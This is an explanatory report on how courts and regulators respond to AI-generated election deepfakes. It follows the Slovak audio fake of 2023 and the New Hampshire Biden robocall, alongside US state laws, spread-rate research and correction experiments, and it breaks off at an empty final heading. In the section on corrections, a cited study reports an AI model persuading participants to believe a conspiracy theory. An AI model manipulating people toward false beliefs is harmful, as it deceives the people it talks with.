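# How fast courts and regulators can act against AI-generated election deception

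## What it takes to stop a fake by law before a vote

Synthetic media is audio, images or video generated or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes of candidates have circulated in election campaigns in many countries. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported that about 31 American states regulate them and that at least 28 of those states require a disclosure on AI-generated content. Congress has set no federal standard.

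The main obstacle to enforcing such a rule before a vote is time. A candidate who wants to force a deepfake offline usually needs a decision from a court, an electoral tribunal or a regulator. That body has to establish who posted the material, hear the poster's response and decide whether the material is false. A fake can reach a large audience in the hours this takes, and one posted in the last days of a campaign leaves little time for these steps.

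### A fake posted two days before polling

Slovakia held a parliamentary election on Saturday 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a fabricated audio conversation about buying votes in Roma villages began to circulate in a clip just over two minutes long. It used AI-generated imitations of the voices of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, and showed still photographs of them both.

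The International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom organisation, reconstructed the day with the German newspaper taz. According to IPI's *Fake Voices of Europe*, metadata dates the file to 10:04. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his channel on the messaging service Telegram. At 15:05 Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience. Tódová learned of it around 15:20, when a Facebook user sent her a link. Denník N called it a hoax at 15:58, and the police posted a general warning about manipulated recordings at 16:41. The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook's owner, Meta, published a longer analysis at 21:51.

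The denial came quickly, less than four hours after the earliest traced post, but the clip stayed up. Facebook labelled it as false without deleting it, and IPI still found it on both Facebook and Telegram long after the election. An AFP fact-checker estimated that at least 100,000 people saw it on Facebook, with another 30,000 views on Instagram, according to *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, from the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO).

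Slovak law made it harder to spread a rebuttal of the fake. The country bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, a period known as electoral silence, which had begun that same morning. Media outlets and politicians were supposed to keep quiet about the election during that time.

Šimečka's party lost, and some commentators called the election the first that deepfakes had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) doubt this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. They point out that supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, were often unwilling to talk to pollsters, so his real deficit was probably smaller than the polls showed, and that over half the population already believed stories about election manipulation. The case is therefore better evidence about speed than about whether deepfakes changed the result.

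### The stages of a legal response

Nobody can complain about a fake they have not seen. In Slovakia, the clip reached one of the people in it more than three hours after Harabin's post. This delay can be much longer when a fake spreads privately. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced part of the clip's spread to chain emails, and De Nadal and Jančárik stress how little outsiders can see of encrypted messaging apps.

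**Choosing where to complain.** Denník N went to the police. The matter passed to an Interior Ministry unit for hybrid threats, whose head urged the platforms to delete or flag the video, though they were free to decline. Meta's own rules were of limited help because its policy on manipulated media then covered faked video but not faked audio, according to a Wired report quoted in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (Schneier, 2023). Platform rules can also catch a deepfake for reasons unrelated to deceiving voters. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the company's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician, ruling that it contained hate speech against refugees.

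In the United States, who can go to court over an election deepfake depends on the state. In Indiana the affected candidate can bring a complaint, while in New Mexico the attorney general, local prosecutors and voters' organisations can do so too (Goldberg, 2025, *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*). Allowing others to bring a complaint matters in small races, where a candidate may not be able to afford a lawyer at short notice.

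A complainant also needs an identifiable person to complain against. Harabin had forwarded the Slovak clip from an account called "Gabika Ha", and its origin before that was unknown. A court could in principle have ordered Harabin and Marček to delete their posts, since both had acted under their own names, but it could not have ordered the unidentified author to do anything.

The person shown in a deepfake knows at once that it is false, but assembling the evidence to convince a judge takes time. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* requires "clear and convincing evidence" for a quick ruling, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. The candidate must also show that the item is not parody, satire or commentary, and that the publisher either failed to disclose the impersonation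 or made one that a reasonable person would not find obvious.

Evidence of what the publisher knew is even harder to get. According to Goldberg, campaigns must ask for an emergency order almost as soon as they sue, before the two sides exchange the documents that may hold the proof they need. A candidate who waits for that evidence suffers the harm in the meantime.

Some legislatures have set deadlines for judges to rule. An Arizona judge must rule within two days of receiving the papers, not counting Saturdays, Sundays and court holidays. If a motion arrives on the Friday before a Tuesday election, the ruling is due on election day. If Slovakia had had the same rule, a judge who received the complaint on the Thursday afternoon before the vote would have had until Monday, two days after the vote.

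A deadline also helps only if a case triggers it. Joseph Chaplik, a candidate in a Republican congressional primary in Arizona, sued a political committee on 9 July 2026, twelve days before the vote, partly over signs that carried AI-generated images of him. With less than a week to go, the court had neither held nor scheduled a hearing, according to Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads*. Chaplik had asked for an injunction, but it is not known whether he also filed the separate motion that triggers the two-day deadline.

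**Service.** Courts generally expect the defendant to be served, meaning formally given the court papers, before they rule. Arizona's law requires the candidate to make diligent efforts to serve the defendant and to give prompt actual notice. The judge may proceed against an absent defendant only if the candidate swears to the complaint and explains why service failed. If the account is anonymous, there may be no address to try. If the poster or platform is abroad, the papers may have to go through foreign authorities, who have no reason to hurry for another country's election.

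A removal order normally identifies particular posts, and by the time it arrives, there are other copies. The Slovak clip was on TikTok and mailing lists less than an hour after Marček's Facebook post, and an order to a platform cannot recall emails. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI that "the damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days."

### The orders available

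Many candidates begin with a lawyer's letter, which costs little but is not legally binding. In late September 2026, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, demanded that her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, stop posting AI videos, including one from August, that made her appear to say things she had not said. Walker reports that he replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

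An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as taking down a video. American courts have two emergency forms. A temporary restraining order is short, and a judge can grant it before hearing the other side; in federal court it lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. It is less useful against speech than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in 1968, in *Carroll v. Princess Anne*, that judges may not silence a speaker in this way without an attempt at notice where notice is possible. A preliminary injunction comes after both sides have had a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. Federal judges apply a four-part test, which the Supreme Court restated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The applicant must show that:

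- they are likely to win the case in the end;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot put right;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours them;
- the order would serve the public interest.

A candidate facing a convincing fake on the eve of a vote has a good argument on irreparable harm, since no court can rerun the last weekend of a campaign, but waiting to sue weakens that argument. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction to a Minnesota politician challenging the state's deepfake law, because she had waited 16 months to ask for one, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). Most candidates will struggle to show likely success, because a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker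 knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. When federal judges consider the public interest, they also weigh the Purcell principle against changing election rules shortly before an election.

American judges can act late in a campaign when these obstacles are absent. On 30 October 2026, four days before the midterm elections, a federal judge ordered the government to pull three taxpayer-funded commercials (Phillips, 2026, *3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads must be taken down, judge rules*). AI was not the deciding issue in the case, and the speaker was the government, which cannot claim a private citizen's free-speech protection.

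Arizona tries to get around the difficulty with a court declaration. For most political deepfakes, a judge can rule that the recording is an impersonation but cannot order anyone to remove it, because the statute allows injunctions only for sexual depictions of people who are not public figures. The candidate can show the ruling to voters and journalists.

Courts elsewhere can often issue interim orders against the platform itself, and these hold until a fuller hearing. The Delhi High Court did this in September 2026, when it ordered Meta to immediately remove a morphed picture of a woman with India's prime minister, according to Rediff's *Matter of country's PM* (2026). Some countries also let officials issue removal orders without a judge, which avoids the wait for a hearing but lets an arm of the government decide what voters may see.

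Giving the job to a regulator does not guarantee speed. On 5 August 2026, Cathy Kipp, a Colorado state senator, complained to the secretary of state's office about an AI video that showed her as a grocery cashier refusing to hand over a customer's change. Wilson (2026) reported in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law* that the office was still preparing to investigate almost three weeks later. A hearing officer later dismissed the complaint because the video was parody. *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (Focal News, 2026) reported the dismissal on 25 November, three weeks after the election. The delay did not leave an unlawful video in front of voters, but a ruling on a valid complaint would have come too late on the same schedule.

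Fines and prosecution come after the event, so they can work only by deterring the next person. Texas makes it a crime to publish a political deepfake within 30 days of an election with intent to influence the result. When Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint there in September 2026 against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, the parties had not yet settled whether the 30 days are counted back from election day or from the start of early voting. The threat of prosecution also does little to deter someone who expects to stay anonymous. In Slovakia, a prosecutor refused to open a case on the clip in January 2024, but by March a prosecutor had decided to investigate, according to an update to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023). Police halted the inquiry that October because they could not find the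 clip's author. After Tódová complained, the prosecutor sent them back for what CEDMO counts as a third attempt.

### Two American obstacles: prior restraint and Section 230

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before a final ruling that the speech is unlawful. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional and consider them worse than later punishment because the public never hears the speech. In the best-known example, the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A preliminary injunction against a campaign video faces the same presumption because it comes before trial. Minnesota goes further and allows an injunction against a person "reasonably believed to be about to violate" its deepfake law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*.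 Gregg Leslie, who directs a First Amendment clinic at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that orders of this kind "should be very rare in speech cases". The statutes themselves have also faced free-speech objections. In September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from applying its AI advertising law to a former legislator and a political committee, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026).

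Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. A candidate can sue the person who posted a deepfake but ordinarily cannot sue Facebook or X for hosting it, although either company may choose to remove it. California tried to require large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, but a federal judge, John Mendez, struck the law down in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He relied on Section 230 (Washington Examiner, *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). Section 230 matters most when the poster is anonymous or abroad, because the platform is then the only party within reach that can delete the video, and an American court usually cannot order it to do so.

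### What counts as "in time"

Whether an order comes in time depends on the measure used. The strictest is whether it takes effect before most people have seen the fake, which may leave only hours, depending on how fast the material spreads. Denník N's denial appeared 53 minutes after the clip reached Facebook, faster than any ordinary court procedure.

An order that takes effect before polls open comes too late for people who have already seen the fake, but it can still protect voters who haven't, and the candidate can cite it in response. In Slovakia, such an order had to take effect by Saturday morning, when polls opened. Early and postal voting shorten the time available, because some people have already voted when the fake appears.

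The loosest deadline is when the result becomes final, after any recount or legal challenge. Until then, a tribunal with power to annul an election could in theory still act on a deepfake. It would have to judge whether the fake had changed the outcome, and the argument over the Slovak result suggests this is hard to prove.

This section compares cases using five dates, with hours where recorded: the first post, the complaint, the order, the removal and the opening of the polls. The time to order runs from the complaint until the court or regulator decides. The time to removal runs from the first post until the identified copies are gone. "Not known" means the information is missing from the record. The sequence for the Slovak clip was as follows.

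| Event | Slovakia, 2023 |
|---|---|
| First post | 28 September, 12:05 (earliest traced; original source not known) |
| Complaint | 28 September, afternoon, to the police; exact hour not known |
| Order | None recorded; a ministry official asked platforms to delete or flag the clip |
| Removal | Not removed from Facebook or Telegram; Facebook added a label |
| Polling | 30 September |

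## How fast false election content spreads and what a late removal still prevents

How much a removal order can still prevent depends on when a post gets its views. An order on the second day prevents almost nothing if most views came in the first two hours, but it still does a lot of good if they build up over a week. Researchers have timed the views of ordinary posts and news videos quite precisely. Studies of AI-generated political content have concentrated on how far it spreads, so estimates of how long a court has to act must rely on timing data from other material.

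### How quickly a post finds its audience

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known measurement of how fast false news spreads, though it predates generative AI. It tracked about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one original post. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news reached 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false news reached 10,000.

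Popular accounts did not cause the difference, since people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average. After allowing for differences between accounts, the researchers found that a falsehood was still 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true story. Bots sped up true and false stories equally. The most likely explanation the researchers found was that false stories were more novel. This puts denials at a disadvantage, because a denial is usually less novel than the claim. The sample covers only stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, on a platform that has since changed its owner and name, so the exact ratios may not apply today.

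A post's half-life, the time it takes to receive half of all the views it will ever get, is the more useful measure of how long a court has to act. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over 11 hours, and once more after 24 hours. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its 24-hour views. The mean was 131.6 minutes because a minority of tweets took much longer. In a companion sample, views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting.

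Eighty minutes is probably too short an estimate for a successful fake. Pfeffer and colleagues counted only the first day's views, but about a third of tweets gained over 10% more views in the next two days, and 5.5% gained over 50% more. Most of their tweets also had small audiences, with a median of seven views after half an hour in the companion sample. A viral fake is more likely to resemble the few tweets that keep gaining views.

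Other platforms are slower. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, tracked 48,406 videos from news channels in 75 countries and found that half of the first day's views arrived within about seven hours on average. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The two YouTube figures differ largely because Sargsyan and colleagues looked only at news and stopped after one day.

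### How far AI-generated content travels

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, estimated that AI had produced about 12% of the images in their data from X on the 2024 American presidential election. About a tenth of the accounts spreading images were responsible for 80% of the AI-generated ones.

Most AI-generated election images reach few people. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector over the images in 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the week around the vote. It flagged 5.9% of them, including many memes and harmless edits. Six months later, posts with flagged images accounted for 0.5% of the views on X, and politically harmful ones for 0.1%. Realistic fabrications resembling news photographs were rarer but drew more views than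 most other political types. The study did not cover video or audio, and in a test the detector missed about a fifth of AI-generated images.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It covers 82,076 posts on X that users had marked as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system of crowd-written corrections. Of these, 7.33% were AI-generated. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts and to be less believable than other misinformation, yet they were more likely to go viral. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The AI-generated share of misinformation was 1.56 times as high among the top 1% of image posts by engagement as among all image posts. For video, the ratio was 1.25.

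The two studies disagree mostly because they use different comparison groups. Livernoche and colleagues compared AI-generated images with all other election images, while Drolsbach and colleagues compared them with false posts that had already attracted enough attention to receive a correction. Almost no one sees a typical AI image, but a few reach a very large audience, and those are the ones candidates are likely to go to court over.

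### A simple formula for late removal

The simplest estimate assumes that a post's rate of new views halves in every period of length h, called the half-life. Half of the post's total views are still to come after one half-life, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three. In general, the share still to come at time t is 2^(−t/h), which is the most that removing the post at that time can prevent.

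| Removal after | Half-life of 80 minutes | Half-life of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.5% | 89% |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 71% |
| 48 hours | practically zero | 25% |

A removal order issued the same evening prevents almost no views on a platform where content spreads quickly, but on a slower platform an order issued two days later still prevents a quarter of the views.

Some of those views would have come after the election, too late to affect it. If the polls open T hours after the first post, removal at hour t prevents a share of the fake's total views equal to 2^(−t/h) − 2^(−T/h) before the polls open. For a fake with a 24-hour half-life that appears 48 hours before the polls open, removal after 12 hours prevents 46% of its total views before the vote. It also prevents another 25% that would have come after the polls opened.

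The exponential formula underestimates the share of views that come in later hours. Pfeffer and colleagues found that a tweet's new views fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age, much more slowly than under exponential decay. They described the running total for many tweets with a logarithmic curve, proportional to log(at + 1), where a sets the pace. With a half-life of 80 minutes, that curve leaves 31% of the first day's views still to come after four hours and 12% after 12 hours, compared with 12.5% and 0.2% under the exponential formula.

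The half-life calculation also treats a fake as a single post. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that many AI fakes had spread across several platforms, with more items on Facebook but greater virality on X. If a copy posted at time s will eventually draw N views, with half-life h, it still has N × 2^(−(t − s)/h) views to come at time t. The fake's remaining audience is the sum over all copies. An order against one post prevents only that copy's remaining views, and anyone who saved the file can post it again.

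A large account or a television report can revive a fake that had almost stopped spreading. A formula in which spread only declines after the first post cannot predict this, or account for copies sent in private messages, which remain after the original post is removed. Early removal is therefore more valuable than the table suggests, because it leaves fewer people with a copy to pass on, and a late order against a single link is less valuable.

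### Two richer models

Schneider and Rizoiu model how one harmful post prompts others, which prompt more in turn. Each post directly prompts n* harmful posts on average. Because n* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the first post and all its descendants total 1/(1 − n*) posts on average. If moderators delete every harmful post at a fixed age, each one directly prompts a smaller average number, m, and the share of harm avoided is (n* − m)/(1 − m).

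They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, n* was 0.75 and the half-life was 7.5 minutes; for #americafirst, n* was 0.44 and the half-life was 14 minutes. Removal after 24 hours avoided 29% of the harm in the #climatescam discussions and 13% in the #americafirst discussions.

With a half-life of 7.5 minutes, the simple formula would leave no harm to prevent after a day. The model leaves 29%, partly because its decay has a long tail. After 24 hours, a #climatescam post still has about 14% of its direct offspring to come, and each of those would have had descendants too. Removing each post at that point cuts its average direct offspring from 0.75 to about 0.65, which shrinks the average chain from 4 posts to about 2.8. More contagious material can therefore leave moderators more time. To avoid a fifth of the harm, they had to act within 2.2 hours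 on #americafirst but had more than 24 hours on #climatescam.

The estimate assumes that every harmful descendant also comes down 24 hours after it appears, which only continuous moderation could achieve. Schneider and Rizoiu took 24 hours to be the European Union's deadline, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, requires platforms only to act "expeditiously".

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported much more hopeful figures for fast removal in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They simulated about 10,000 users, linked by follower connections from real Twitter data, who post, read their feeds and reshare posts from them. Illegal posts disappear after random delays, with the average set for each simulation. An average delay under nine hours cut the number of people who saw illegal content, and the number of times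 they saw it, by 95 to 100%. An average of one day cut both by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal no longer reduced the amount of illegal content in circulation.

The 60% and the 29% both describe removal after a day, but the two studies model that delay differently. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, a day is the average, so half the posts are gone within 17 hours and some within minutes. They also delete a message and all its reshares from every feed at once. Schneider and Rizoiu leave every post up for the full 24 hours and start a separate 24 hours for each new post.

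Content in the simulation also seems to spread more slowly than real tweets. If removal times vary as Truong and colleagues assume but views follow the simple formula with an 80-minute half-life, an average delay of nine hours prevents only about 18% of views. Schneider and Rizoiu's figures are therefore a better guide to the effect of a court order against identified posts, though they probably overstate it because other copies stay up. The 60% figure is closer to what a platform might achieve if it could find and delete every copy at once.

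In practice, platforms remove content more slowly than either model requires. Truong and colleagues used the platforms' own reports to the EU for 2024 to estimate that content labelled illegal had stayed online for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. The average was 174 days for the 254 YouTube items listed under court orders. These figures count from the first post, and the YouTube cases mostly concern copyright and privacy, so they do not measure how quickly a platform obeys a judge. The platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after being notified, which suggests that much of the delay comes before any complaint.

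### The Slovak recording

According to Kőváry Sólymos, the earliest traceable copy of the Slovak clip was a Telegram post by Štefan Harabin, which drew just over 13,000 views. Peter Marček posted the clip on two Facebook accounts at about 15:05, and those posts drew about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. An order against Harabin's post alone would therefore have missed most of the audience.

The fake spread on Facebook mainly through personal profiles, which made it hard to track from outside. CrowdTangle, Meta's monitoring tool at the time, covered only public groups, pages and verified profiles. A CrowdTangle search found 20 posts about the fake in the last week of September. AFP's fact-checkers started work at 15:45, after outside experts, not Meta, had alerted them.

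Hourly view counts for Marček's posts are not known, but Facebook's 105-minute half-life gives a rough estimate. On that estimate, about 70% of the views were still to come when Denník N published its denial at 15:58, and 53% when the police posted their warning at 16:41. By the time AFP's analysis appeared at 21:51 and gave Facebook grounds for a label, only 7% remained. A court order a day after the posts would have prevented about four of the 50,000 views. The long tail would have made the true number higher, but most of the views would already have happened.

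The Slovak Media Services Board, the country's media regulator, also alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Kőváry Sólymos reports that the platforms blocked or deleted the content, but Marček's post stayed up.

The clip's release during the electoral silence fits a wider pattern. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that people used deepfakes largely in short strategic windows when opinions were contested and changing fast, including media blackouts before elections. The clip's story also matched claims already circulating. That same morning, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of arranging a victory for Progressive Slovakia. Daniel Milo, who ran the Interior Ministry's unit for hybrid threats, saw similarities between the accusation and the clip but could not prove a connection.

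Whether the clip moved votes is still disputed. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said it "swung" the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, argues that the clip helped bring out disenchanted voters for Robert Fico, but acknowledges that this analysis is speculative because data is lacking.

The gap between Michal Šimečka's lead in the exit polls and his eventual loss is weak evidence that the clip was decisive, though people who believe it was often cite it. Exit pollsters interview people who have already voted, so a voter whom the clip had turned against Šimečka would have reported the new choice. The gap therefore cannot measure the clip's effect.

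The margin also makes it harder to argue that the clip decided the election. Fico's party, Smer, finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To change which party came first, the clip would have had to switch about 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, a number equal to more than half of its 130,000 known views on Facebook and Instagram.

Those counts leave out email and private messages, and a fake can also affect turnout by keeping some people at home and bringing others out to vote. De Nadal and Jančárik add in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that findings of low exposure to misinformation in richer countries may not hold in Slovakia, where trust in the news is very low and politicians themselves spread falsehoods. A decisive effect looks unlikely on this evidence, but a smaller one is possible.

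### Whether a correction undoes the damage

People who have already watched a fake need a correction, but experiments suggest that knowing a video is fake does not fully cancel its effect.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two, people watched a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe, and in the third they watched one of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

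In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of what the video showed. With the warning, 47.1% still did. Among people who watched a version with the confession obscured by noise, 10.4% did. The third experiment found a similar drop, from 87.5% without a warning to 56% with one. In each experiment, roughly half of the participants who had been warned and said they believed the video was fake still relied on it.

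The people in the videos were fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story. The warning also came before the video, whereas in a campaign it usually comes afterwards. Stronger wording may not help much. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings about a fake video in which a witness accuses someone of a crime, and found that also discrediting the witness did not make the warnings more effective.

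Evidence on corrections after exposure is more encouraging, though it comes from a different kind of deception. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants believed a conspiracy theory more after talking with an AI model that argued for it. A corrective debriefing then lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. False beliefs can therefore be reversed when the correction is prompt and reaches everyone affected. Researchers can ensure this in a laboratory, but a campaign depends on news reports, official statements and Community Notes, which many of the original viewers may never see.

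A court or platform that hurries and wrongly declares a real recording fake can also mislead voters. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants watched a genuine recording of the confession with a false warning that it was a deepfake. The share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

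## The fake Biden call in New Hampshire and the penalties that followed the vote

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording, in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The state's presidential primary, which helps choose each party's nominee, was two days later. The voice told people to "save your vote for the November election", although anyone who votes in a primary can vote in November too.

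Investigators never found whoever made the Slovak clip, but those in New Hampshire identified the man responsible for the fake Biden call within weeks, and he admitted it. The case shows how much the law can achieve when the culprit is known and within its jurisdiction.

### How the calls were made

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies and broadcasters, later obtained the emails arranging the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer asked a firm called Voice Broadcasting on Friday 19 January to prepare about 25,000 calls for Sunday night. At 08:57 on Saturday he emailed a script to a New Orleans magician he knew, who cloned Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs. The magician sent back two versions at 10:13 and received $150.

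Kramer also spoofed the caller ID so that the calls displayed the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was the treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, as he was not on the ballot because the state and the national party had quarrelled over the date of the primary. Kramer used her number after looking up the group's campaign finance filings.

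Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls. Kramer had told the company to start at 18:15, and the last call went out at 19:12, about 34 hours after he had emailed the script. Unlike a Facebook post, which keeps gaining views, these calls were over in about an hour, before any court could have stopped them. Some recordings were probably still unheard on answering machines, but the only useful step left before Tuesday was to tell voters that the message was false.

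### What officials did before the vote

Strangers began phoning Sullivan at 18:17 about a call they thought she had made. By about 20:00 she had received eleven calls. She spent that evening and the next day correcting the message for as many people as she could. At 09:11 on Monday she emailed a complaint to the state attorney general's office.

The attorney general, John Formella, responded the same day in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024). He told voters to disregard the message and explained that voting in the primary would not stop them voting in November. The White House confirmed that the call was fake, and national news organisations covered it widely on Monday.

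Nobody has measured how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kramer denied that it reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, according to Fortune (2024). The easy win makes it very unlikely that 9,581 calls changed the result, though some recipients may still have been deterred from voting. The three voters who later sued Kramer had all recognised the call as fake and voted anyway.

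No court or regulator issued an order before the polls opened, so the public warning was the only official action that could have helped voters on Tuesday.

### How investigators traced the calls

Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen but not the phone companies' records. A call usually passes through several companies, and each one records which company or customer handed it the call, so investigators can trace the call back to its source.

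By 31 January, an industry consortium that traces calls for the FCC had identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier in the chain. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. In reply to an FCC subpoena on 7 February, Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership, had used its equipment to place the calls for Kramer.

On 6 February, two weeks after the primary, the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to Lingo, while Formella and a national task force of state attorneys general sent theirs to Life. The FCC also told all other American carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to deal with illegal calls within 48 hours. Formella announced the findings that day in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Kramer's role became public on 23 February, when the magician spoke to NBC News,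 and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

An anonymous post, like the Slovak clip, would have been much harder to trace than the robocall and, once copied, much harder to stop. Carriers must follow the FCC's rules to stay in business, so they take a threat to cut them off from the network seriously, whereas Section 230 shields social media platforms. The robocall rules also avoid much of the free-speech problem, because a regulator can often enforce them without deciding whether a political statement is true. They require callers to get consent before playing a recording to a home telephone, and they forbid deceptive caller ID.

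These advantages have limits. If the caller had used foreign carriers, the trace could have ended abroad, and even this domestic one took ten days to reach Lingo.

On 8 February the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", covers voices cloned with AI. The ruling removed any doubt for future cases and made it easier for state attorneys general to sue over such calls. The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, and did not need the ruling to do so.

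### The 6 million dollar fine

The FCC proposed the fine on 23 May 2024 and made it final on 30 September, after Kramer sent no substantive reply. Staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had shown Sullivan's number. The FCC doubled its usual $1,000 per spoofed call because the misconduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful, which gave $6 million for the 3,000 checked calls. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have produced about $19 million.

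Kramer's offence was transmitting false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. The cloned voice helped to prove that intent, but he could have broken the same law with a human impersonator, and he would not have broken it if he had used his own number.

The FCC also sought $2 million from Lingo for allegedly passing on the calls without properly vouching for the caller's number, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) explains. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

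Kramer does not appear to have paid anything, and there is no known lawsuit to collect the money. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), and The Laconia Daily Sun reported the same position that November.

Kramer may never have to pay his FCC fine. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, decided on 4 June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fining phone companies without a jury trial because the fines are not binding. Anyone who refuses to pay owes no interest and faces no further penalty. The Justice Department can sue for the money within five years, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029, but it would have to prove the whole case again, before a jury if he wanted one.

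Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes an FCC fine as "effectively unenforceable" if the Justice Department declines to sue. Loyaan Egal, who co-wrote it, had signed the cease-and-desist letter to Lingo as the FCC's head of enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the decision may encourage more people to refuse payment and wait for a lawsuit.

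The Justice Department sometimes sues to recover forfeiture penalties. It announced a suit against Scott Rhodes, a Montana man, over 4,959 spoofed calls (*Department of Justice Files Suit to Recover Forfeiture Penalty*), and a federal court later ordered him to pay nearly $10 million. But according to techyes (2019), The Wall Street Journal found in March 2019 that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the more than $208 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015, or about three cents for every $1,000.

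### The acquittal and the civil suit

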